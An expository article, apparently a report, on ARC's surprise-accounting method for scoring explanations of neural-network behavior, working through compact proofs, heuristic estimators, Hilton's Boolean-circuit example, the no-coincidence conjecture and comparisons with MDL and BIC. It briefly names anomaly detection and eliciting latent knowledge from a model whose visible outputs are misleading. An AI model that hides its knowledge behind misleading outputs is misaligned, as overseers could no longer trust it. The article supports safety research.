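# Surprise accounting: measuring how well an explanation accounts for a model's behavior

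## What is being scored, and why a score is needed

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring an explanation of a neural network's behavior. The score is a number of bits, and lower is better. A neural network is a program that uses numerical weights to compute its outputs. Training adjusts those weights until the outputs are right, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed surprise accounting in June 2024 in a post by Jacob Hilton, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

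A score is needed because two teams can study the same network and explain its behavior differently. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine elements of a finite group, for instance to compose two shufflings of five objects. One team had concluded that these networks use matrix representations of the group, and another that they sort elements into subsets called cosets. Both teams had evidence. A score should show which account is better and whether the better one is good enough to stop looking.

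### Surprise in bits

An event with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2, so it carries 1 bit. Twenty heads in a row carry 20 bits.

Suppose someone explains the run of 20 heads by pointing out that the coin has two heads. Given that fact, the run was certain, so its surprise falls to zero. But if only one coin in 1,024 has two heads, holding such a coin carries 10 bits of surprise. The explanation reduces the total surprise from 20 bits to 10, so it is worth having. After a run of only five heads, it would raise the total from 5 bits to 10, and luck would be the better explanation. Surprise accounting applies the same calculation to a network's behavior.

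### Proof as a yardstick

ARC came to the idea through formal proof. It had supported a project on the premise that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying it on every input, and that better understanding should give a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head. Its task is to read k whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

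Most of the experiments used k = 4, which allows about 16.8 million input sequences, few enough for a computer to check them all. The team trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 0.9992. All the copies work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight that grows by a factor of roughly 3.4 for each step up in size, and then copies the number it mostly attends to into the output.

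A proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes a lower bound on accuracy, plus a general argument that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation but gives no information about the model.

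Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them in between. Their "cubic" proof uses the fact that the network splits into a few separate paths and that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program only has to check simple sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The amount of computation then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of the sequence length. The "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the interpretation, especially the finding that the matrix governing attention varies in essentially one direction, the size of the number.

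| Proof | Operations, k = 4 | Accuracy bound, k = 4 | Operations, k = 10 | Accuracy bound, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2⁸⁶ (never run in full) | 0.9988 (estimated by sampling) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2²⁸ | 0.914 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2²³ | 0.674 |

There is a trade-off between short proofs and tight bounds. For four numbers, the cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing compute by another factor of sixteen lowers the bound by another 25 points. The bound also depends on how faithful the interpretation is. Among proofs of the same length that treat the attention matrix as one-dimensional, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose matrix was closer to one-dimensional, though with considerable scatter.

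So we judge an explanation by two numbers, the length of its proof and the tightness of the bound. If one explanation gives a proof that is both shorter and tighter, it is the better explanation. We can't rank the cubic proof against the sub-cubic one, because we have no rule for how many extra operations are justified by one more point of accuracy.

Even so, the grading has turned out to be more useful than the guarantees. In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross told Daniel Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a survey of criteria for good explanations in interpretability, likewise treats compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together. In the dispute over group networks, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either earlier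 account. Their own account, which draws on both, gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force, but it certified at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that earlier interpretations of modular addition networks had left unexplained. They found that the layer's neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every input.

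People had to write all of these proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity at many layers into a shared set of features. The method works in principle, but in practice the error terms are too large to give a meaningful bound for a whole model. The bounds for single layers are somewhat informative.

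### Why ARC does not expect proofs to scale

ARC had already predicted this kind of problem. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior being explained. Each interaction becomes an error term, and the proof has to allow for its worst-case value.

The max-of-k model shows how loose a worst-case bound can be. Its attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. After removing the main direction from each, what remains looks like noise, and the product of these remainders is small, about 1.8 by one measure, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2024). A proof that avoids this multiplication must bound each factor separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. That gives about 97 for the same quantity, and the accuracy bound drops sharply.

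More generally, it is hard to prove that structure is absent. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but Gross pointed out to Filan that confirming this for a given collection means comparing them pair by pair. ARC lists well-known examples from other fields, such as the behavior of some cryptographic hash functions and the spread of a gas through a room. In each, the expected outcome seems to follow from the absence of any special structure, but a proof looked out of reach when Hilton wrote.

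Gross is less pessimistic. He told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, and he suggested retraining networks to suppress their noise or rearranging them so that what holds on average holds systematically. The 2026 crosscoder result doesn't refute him, since the paper attributes the problem to a particular way of splitting up the error and predicts better ones. But it shows that the obstacle ARC described in 2024 was still there two years later.

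### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a mathematical argument that assumes, without proof, that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. For example, nobody has pointed out a pattern in the decimal expansion of π that favors any digit, so one treats the digits as uniformly random and estimates that 0 occurs 1/10 of the time. If someone found such a pattern, the estimate would have to change, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever anyone notices later.

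The working rule is the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states it as a default: if you know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, estimate the average of their product as E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]. The quality of the estimate depends on how well you have searched for relations between the quantities. The paper's main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the rule gives roughly N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Accounting for known correlations raises that estimate by about 30%. The rule gives the same first estimate for pairs that differ by 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

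To turn this into mathematics, ARC looks for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm G that takes a quantity Y and an explanation π and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y|π). G is the counterpart of a proof checker in ordinary logic, but it always returns a best guess instead of accepting or rejecting the explanation.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the intended behavior with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any digit is worked out, each of the twenty counts as 4.5, the average digit, so the estimate is 90. Once all twenty arguments are in, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. But the first argument, which shows that the first digit is 5, moves the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, further from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect this of any estimator, however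 good. They also listed six properties a reasonable estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

Informal versions can still be used. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) presents one for a max-of-k model with k = 10. The method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates error terms that the proof bounds. It carries a coarse, ten-value summary of each quantity's distribution through the network and treats quantities as independent where their exact relation would take a lot of computation. For a thoroughly trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. For models of the same size, the cubic proof certifies 0.914 on average.

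The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Wu measured the average probability the model places on the right answer, left out sequences with repeated numbers, and gave an estimate, whereas the proof gives a guarantee. It is also fairly easy to guess a value near 1 for a nearly perfect model. A second test is more informative. Wu made 100 damaged copies of the model by adding random noise to the weights, and the estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. A valid lower bound can never be too high, but Wu's method gives up that guarantee to get a better estimate.

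### Total surprise

There is another price. A proof is valid however its author found it. A heuristic explanation with enough adjustable parts could be tuned to produce almost any number, and its agreement with the facts would then mean little. A score for heuristic explanations therefore has to charge for the adjustable parts. ARC's formula does so:

**total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation**

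The surprise of the explanation measures how many things in it just happened to work out, or equivalently how many free parameters it had. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and in the coin example it was the 10 bits for holding a two-headed coin. The surprise of the behavior given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior remains once you accept the explanation, and it corresponds to how loose a proof's bound is. Both are in bits, so they can be added, unlike operations and points of accuracy. Making an explanation 10 bits longer is worthwhile if it removes more than 10 bits of surprise from the behavior. The sum resembles the one in the minimum description length principle, and Hilton works it through on a small Boolean circuit.

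ARC was comparing the length of arguments with what they explain before it had the formula. In a 2023 interview, Mark Xu, then at ARC, told Filan about a conjecture that any phenomenon has an explanation roughly as short as the phenomenon itself. Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes was a difficult case because the only heuristic argument Xu knew of was about as long as the proof, and the absence of solutions was barely surprising enough to justify an argument of that length.

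The max-of-k estimate shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Wu expected a good explanation of that model to involve no more surprise than a limit set roughly by its number of parameters. He had not done the full accounting, but strongly suspected that his own argument exceeded this limit. By this standard, an estimate can be right to four decimal places and still explain too little for the surprise it involves.

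ARC had three uses in mind for the score. First, it could serve as an objective for automatic search. Gradient descent would adjust the free parameters of a generic explanation to minimize total surprise while the network itself is being trained. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had argued earlier that a formal definition of explanation would make finding one a well-posed search problem. Second, the score determines what counts as an explanation. For a network that has memorized facts, a lookup table is good enough unless another explanation, such as an account of how the network generalizes, has lower total surprise. Third, explanations found by minimizing surprise could help detect anomalous behavior, by flagging outputs that the explanation of normal behavior does not cover, and elicit latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its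 visible outputs are misleading.

Each of these requires computing the score for a real network. Hilton's October 2024 overview of the research program, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, lists "measuring quality" as one subproblem in the work on heuristic explanations, alongside others such as capacity allocation (deciding which behaviors an explanation should cover well). It describes surprise accounting as a potential solution, but one that is "currently an informal framework with many missing details".

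## The calculation, worked through on a small circuit

Hilton's example in the Alignment Research Center post is a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that pass TRUE and FALSE values along wires. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit has two halves, and each receives the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those four results, and one gate combines the last two. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the wires also have NOT gates.

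The circuit looks random apart from its tree shape, yet it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Hilton scores four explanations of this, each adding to the one before.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise of the behavior given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
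| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The surprise values in the second column assume that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and that each possible NOT is equally likely to be present or absent. Hilton concedes that this reference class is somewhat arbitrary.

### Deriving the four totals

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, and 256 of them carry 256 bits.

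The second explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time. Each TRUE now has probability 3/4 and carries log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, which makes 106.25 bits over 256 inputs. One bit of explanation has removed almost 150 bits of surprise, but it doesn't prove that the output is always TRUE, since a circuit that ends in an OR could easily output FALSE for some input.

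The third explanation is based on comparing the circuit's two halves. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT. In later layers, either both do or neither does. There are 15 such pairs (8 in the first layer, then 4, then 2, then 1 made up of the two wires into the final gate), so the pattern adds 15 bits to the 1 bit for the OR.

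This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. A correlation of −1 between two wires means that they always carry opposite values, and 0 means that they have no tendency either way. Counterparts in the first layer start at −1. Each then passes through a gate:

- If one gate is an AND and its counterpart an OR, the outputs are still exact opposites. This is De Morgan's law: negating an AND gives the OR of the negated inputs.
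- If both gates are of the same kind, the correlation averages out to zero. Two ANDs are never TRUE together, two ORs are TRUE together in half of the cases, and the average is a quarter, just as for unrelated values.

The explanation does not yet include how the AND and OR gates are arranged, so the two cases are equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers and is −0.125 at the final gate. If that gate's two inputs were independent, both would be FALSE with probability 0.25. The correlation lowers this to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the final OR outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. Each TRUE output now carries 0.356 bits of surprise, for a total of 91.17 bits. Fifteen bits of explanation have reduced the surprise of the outputs by 15.08 bits.

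The fourth explanation uses the fact that every AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other. There are 7 such pairs, which add 7 bits to the explanation. All the correlations are now exactly −1, so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. The OR of anything and its negation is TRUE, so this last explanation proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains.

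The step from the second explanation to the third lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth explanation depends on it. A search that kept only changes that clearly lowered the total would have stopped at the OR gate, 84 bits above the lowest of the four totals. This matters for ARC's plan to find explanations by gradient descent, which works by small improvements.

### When to stop looking

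A further pattern might bring the total below 23. Hilton's rule for when to stop looking is to compare the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Hilton can apply the rule because he built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied it, negated the copy with De Morgan's law, and joined the two with an OR. The negation fixed 7 gates in the bottom half and whether a NOT appears in each of 14 places there. The final OR and the matching wires into it add two more fixed choices. The total is 23 two-way choices, which equals the total surprise of the fourth explanation. Hilton allows for exceptions if his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

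The construction was redundant, according to a calculation made here that is not in his post. Take the smallest case, with two inputs. The top gate receives x₁ and x₂, the bottom gate receives NOT x₁ and NOT x₂, and an OR joins their outputs. An AND facing an OR gives the constant TRUE, as before. But two ORs do so as well:

(x₁ OR x₂) OR (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂)

is always TRUE, because either x₁ or NOT x₁ is. Only two ANDs fail, for instance when x₁ is TRUE and x₂ is FALSE. Three of the four combinations work, so the requirement costs log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits instead of 1.

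The same argument extends up the tree. A pair of counterpart wires is covered if at least one of the two is TRUE for every input. First-layer pairs are covered, since they are opposites. If two covered pairs feed an AND in one half and an OR in the other, the output pair is also covered. When both inputs to the AND are TRUE, it outputs TRUE. When one of them is FALSE, its counterpart is TRUE, so the OR outputs TRUE. Two ORs also preserve coverage, and only two ANDs can break it. A pair of NOTs higher up exchanges the roles of TRUE and FALSE, so below it the combination to avoid may be two ORs instead. Either way, each of the 7 gate pairs has one combination to avoid. The condition therefore takes 7 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.9 bits instead of 7, and the total falls from 23 to about 18.9.

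Even this is stricter than the behavior requires, because a later pair of gates can mask an earlier bad pair. With the OR and the pattern of NOT gates fixed, about 32% of the possible arrangements of the remaining gates always output TRUE. This adds 1.6 bits of surprise, for a total of 17.6 bits.

So Hilton's circuit has more structure than its behavior requires. His 23 bits measure how he built it, and a match between the two numbers did not rule out a better score. The example also separates two ways of counting bits that he treats as one. The first counts free parameters, so each pair of gates adds 1 bit for the single choice between "same" and "different". The second uses the probability that a random circuit would meet the condition, so a condition that three out of four combinations satisfy adds less than half a bit. The two methods agree only when every fact in the explanation has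 a probability of one half.

### How many observations count

The ranking in the table also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose someone has tried only N of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time. By the same arithmetic (again a calculation made here), the totals are:

- no explanation: N bits
- final OR gate: 1 + 0.415N bits
- OR and pattern of NOT gates: 16 + 0.356N bits
- pattern of all gates: 23 bits

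The OR explanation has lower total surprise than no explanation from the second observation onward. The full explanation overtakes it at N = 54, or at N = 44 if we count the surprise of only the weaker condition on the gates. The pattern of NOT gates doesn't beat the OR explanation until N = 255, and it is never the best of the four.

Someone who stopped at 53 observations would therefore choose the OR explanation, under which a quarter of the remaining 203 inputs should give FALSE. The circuit is the same at 53 observations as at 54. For a circuit with 8 inputs, the obvious number of observations to use is 256, because anyone can try every combination of inputs, but there is no equally obvious number for a language model.

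### Behavior known only from samples

Hilton started from a fact he had checked on every input. A reader of the post pointed out that in practice we have a hope, such as "the model never does this bad thing", and a million random inputs on which it didn't. The reader asked what the explanation should explain in that case.

Hilton gave two answers. The first is to explain a claim that sampling can support, for instance that the model does the bad thing less than once in a million inputs. One finds the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, then uses it to estimate how likely the bad thing is. He expected the 23-bit explanation of the circuit to remain the best one for the weaker claim that it outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it does remain the best of his four. The weaker claim allows up to two FALSE outputs, which brings the OR explanation down to about 95 bits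 (calculated here), still far above 23. The 23-bit explanation also shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

The explanation does more than extrapolate from the sampled inputs because it refers to the gates. Suppose another circuit gives FALSE on one input out of 256. Testing 54 inputs at random has a 79% chance of missing it. But that circuit can't have the full pattern of gates, so anyone who checks the pattern will find that it doesn't fit. The OR explanation offers no such check, since it fits both circuits equally well. The method therefore works when the sampled claim is surprising enough to justify an explanation that also determines the outputs on the unsampled inputs.

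Hilton's second answer has two stages. The first is to find the best explanation of why the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has the value it does. This should reward a rich account of the model's behavior in general. The second is to adjust that explanation using a different objective, which concentrates on the rare inputs where the bad thing might happen. He compared this to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The adjustment is necessary because something that happens once in a million inputs hardly changes the average loss, so covering it adds almost nothing to an explanation of the loss. ARC was already considering using objectives other than surprise accounting at this second stage.

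### Does a good explanation always exist?

A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. If the circuit computed one, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than the starting one, which treats the output as random. ARC's program depends on the assumption that behavior with no good explanation is also behavior that nobody should find surprising.

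The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, someone should be able to say why. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically, but when ARC wrote about it, the only proof relied on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

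In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers used bits to measure how unlikely a coincidence must be before it needs a reason. A fact needs a reason only when its improbability, measured in bits, far exceeds the number of bits needed to specify which fact to state. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be true by chance. The hash function's outputs don't need a reason either, because any particular list of 256 outputs has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and writing the list down takes 256 bits.

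In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman stated a version precise enough to be true or false. ARC had first tried the behavior in Hilton's example, a circuit that gives the same output on every input, but dropped it for two reasons. A checker could test for that behavior by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without an explanation. Random circuits also don't behave like random functions, and in some natural families most of the deep ones have a constant output.

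Hilton's layout shows a milder form of the second problem. If coin flips determine every gate and every NOT in it, about 4.9% of the resulting circuits output TRUE on all 256 inputs (calculated for this report), so the behavior carries 4.3 bits of surprise before any explanation. The figure of 256 bits assumes that the outputs are independent of one another, which is false for a single small circuit. The lower figure also creates a problem for measuring an explanation's surprise by its probability. The statement "This is one of the circuits that always output TRUE" would carry 4.3 bits of surprise and leave none in the behavior. Its total would be lower than that of every explanation in the table, although it only restates the behavior.

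ARC therefore moved to reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Deep random circuits of this type are thought to behave like random shufflings of all the possible strings of bits. The circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is

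(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, so having none carries roughly 1,477 bits of surprise. Some circuits have none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a single efficient checking program can recognize all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short string of advice, and accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the property must have some advice that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits must have none. "Efficient" and "short" mean that running time and advice length grow only polynomially with the circuit's size.

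The 99% keeps the conjecture from being far too strong. ARC points out that a 100% version would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked feature, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists disbelieve this, and so does ARC. The 99% version lets the checker accept a circuit merely for having suspicious structure. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property, so the checker may have to accept it without knowing whether the property holds. There may be little room to raise the 99%. According to a comment on *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, only exponentially many circuits of a given size exist, so a checker whose error rate could be lowered efficiently enough would eventually make no errors.

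Evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC sampled small reversible circuits that have the property and found obvious structure in each that explains it. For large circuits, it relies on the same intuition as Gowers. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* cited Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC answers that such facts are rarely surprising. There may be no reason that a given program halts after exactly 100 steps, but some program was bound to. The property of the reversible circuits is so improbable that one would not expect chance to produce it in any circuit. This is a good answer to the critic's examples, but it doesn't show that every circuit with the property has a reason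 that fits in a short string.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, extended the question to neural networks with random weights. They ran into the same obstacle as ARC did with ordinary circuits. With ReLU, a common activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input), different inputs give increasingly similar outputs as a random network gets deeper, so constant behavior is unremarkable. They showed that in very wide networks the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU shifted down by 1/√(2π). For these networks they propose a new coincidence, that none of a given set of inputs produces an output whose entries are all negative. They don't predict whether the conjecture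 holds. If it fails, they write, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

Progress on this has been slow since then. ARC's recent results mostly concern the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how accurately one can estimate a network's behavior from its weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher admits that the organization does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure accounts for a strange behavior, and calls continued failure a serious warning sign.

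A short explanation could also exist but be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the original program and the scrambling could together be a short explanation of its behavior, but there might be no feasible way to recover that explanation from the finished weights. ARC tries to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

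## How the score relates to compression, and what it leaves undefined

Statistics already had a rule of the same form as total surprise. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978 as a way to choose among hypotheses by counting bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version: for data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

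**L(H) + L(D|H)**

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. Suppose the data are points on a graph and the hypotheses are polynomial curves. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which also take bits to describe. A curve through every point leaves no errors but can need as many coefficients as there are points. The sum of L(H) and L(D|H) is usually smallest for a curve of intermediate complexity.

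The second terms of the two formulas match exactly. If a hypothesis assigns the data probability P, the natural code for the data uses −log₂ P bits, which is the surprise of the data given the hypothesis. The first terms also correspond, since both count the bits needed to specify whatever had to be fixed before looking at the remaining data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has the same two parts. In bits, its penalty for a model with k adjustable parameters and n observations is (k/2) log₂ n. The usual form uses natural logarithms and doubles both parts.

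| Method | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| MDL | Bits to describe the hypothesis | Bits to describe the data, given the hypothesis |
| BIC, in bits | (k/2) log₂ n | Surprise of the data under the best-fitting parameters |
| Surprise accounting | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behavior, given the explanation |

ARC calls total surprise very similar to the BIC. The two sums have a similar form, but they assign different numbers of bits to each parameter. The BIC assigns ½ log₂ n bits because n observations typically determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. That leaves about √n distinguishable values, and picking one takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits, or 4 bits for 256 observations. Hilton's free parameters are two-way choices, such as AND or OR, so each adds 1 bit however many inputs are tested.

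### What counts as the data

Replying to a reader of ARC's post, Hilton said that surprise accounting and MDL share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset. If the dataset is the circuit's 256 input-output pairs, MDL selects a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. If the circuit has to contain gates, MDL selects x₁ OR (NOT x₁). Surprise accounting explains why the given circuit behaves as it does, so it can't switch to a simpler one.

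A calculation made for this report suggests that MDL would not do the same job as surprise accounting, even if the circuit were part of the data. Given its tree shape, Hilton's circuit has 15 gates and 30 places where a NOT could appear, so it takes 45 bits to describe. The outputs then take no further bits, since anyone can run the circuit. The explanation doesn't reduce the total, because stating the 23 facts in the full pattern leaves 22 bits of the circuit to specify, which still makes 45.

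If the data is instead the circuit alone, the pattern is useful. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* analyzes descriptions that first specify a set containing the data and then give the data's position in a list of the set's members. Here the set is the 2²² circuits that fit the pattern, so the position takes 22 bits. The circuit takes 45 bits without the pattern, so the pattern saves 23 bits, minus the bits needed to state the pattern itself.

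Surprise accounting adds these same 23 bits to the explanation's total surprise, whereas here they shorten the description of the circuit. An improbable pattern makes a circuit easier to describe, but it explains the circuit's behavior poorly unless it removes at least as much surprise from the outputs as it adds. The two methods therefore still differ when the circuit is the data being compressed.

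### The reference class

The figure of 23 bits depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. That probability depends on the reference class, which is the set of circuits we treat this one as drawn from, with a probability for each. The counterpart in MDL is the choice of a code for hypotheses, because describing a hypothesis in L bits amounts to giving it probability 2⁻ᴸ. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, which leaves simple MDL "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

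Another reader asked Hilton why noticing the final OR gate takes only 1 bit. That bit specifies the gate's type, but the explanation also has to identify which gate it is. Picking one of 15 gates takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, and picking one weight in a network with a billion weights would take about 30. ARC counts bits of this kind in its discussion of coincidences but leaves them out of the circuit calculation.

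Hilton replied that the 1 bit followed from his choice to consider only AND and OR gates. He called the arbitrariness of that choice an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. He said ARC was preparing a paper on the topic but had not resolved the core issue.

A different class of possible gates changes these numbers. There are 16 possible functions of two TRUE/FALSE inputs. If each gate could have been any of them, noticing the OR would take 4 bits, and noticing that each gate in the bottom half is the one De Morgan's law requires would take 4 bits for each of the 7 pairs. The NOT gates still take 15 bits, so the full explanation takes 4 + 15 + 28 = 47 bits instead of 23. It is still the best of the four on all 256 inputs, but it overtakes the OR explanation at 104 observations instead of 54. Someone who had tried 80 inputs would therefore choose a different explanation depending on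 which gates they thought the circuit might have contained.

Hilton wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on "subjective" ones that match no precise probability distribution. That flexibility carries a risk similar to one Grünwald describes in MDL, which arises if the code may change with the number of observations. For a sequence of n bits, one could choose a code that covers only rules predicting each bit with certainty from the earlier ones. MDL would then always select a rule that fits perfectly, and would overfit no matter how long the sequence became. Similarly, someone who chose the reference class after studying a circuit could pick one in which every circuit has the pattern, and the explanation would add no surprise.

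A later, refined version of MDL partly addresses this. It fixes a family of hypotheses and adds a penalty for the family's richness, roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in it that one could tell apart using the data. Two families with the same number of parameters can therefore receive different penalties. Grünwald cites an experiment with two formulas for how perceived brightness depends on light intensity, each with two parameters. The researchers generated small samples from one formula, yet the other fitted better in 67% of trials because it is more flexible. To score heuristic explanations this way, ARC would first have to fix the family of permitted explanations, which it has not done.

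*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part description of a neural network also requires rounding its weights, and that the precision chosen affects the trade-off between the two parts. The paper instead uses a code that predicts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the surprise, which avoids describing the weights. This is a good way to measure how well a method learns, but ARC can't use it because it produces no explanation to inspect.

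### Why agreement up to a constant does not help

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, seems to offer a solution. This length depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching between any two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It hardly matters for a string of billions of bits. But 23 bits is less than three characters of ordinary program text, and a translator is normally far longer than that, so the theorem is consistent with almost any ranking of the four explanations of Hilton's circuit. Grünwald likewise notes that with small samples, the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable,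 meaning that no program can find the shortest description of every string.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes. Universal codes, meaning those that no other two-part code beats by more than a constant, have the same minimum length up to a constant. The paper also stresses how much freedom remains in specifying such a code, and that the probabilities it assigns to weights determine which solutions it favors. For a large network, the constant is small compared with the total, but we choose between explanations by the difference in their totals, which the constant could exceed. In Hilton's table, the second and third explanations differ by less than a tenth of a bit.

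### ARC's later attempt to do without a distribution

In their October 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty from another direction. They wanted an estimator that can't predict its own errors. If G's estimates were too low whenever some easily computed quantity X was high, G should already have corrected for that. One way to make this precise is to choose a distribution of problems and require that the errors be uncorrelated with X across it:

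E[(Y − G(Y|π)) · X] = 0

They tested the requirement on two problems and found obstacles in both. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated random variables. Even for two simple arguments, computing the best weighted combination of their estimates is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

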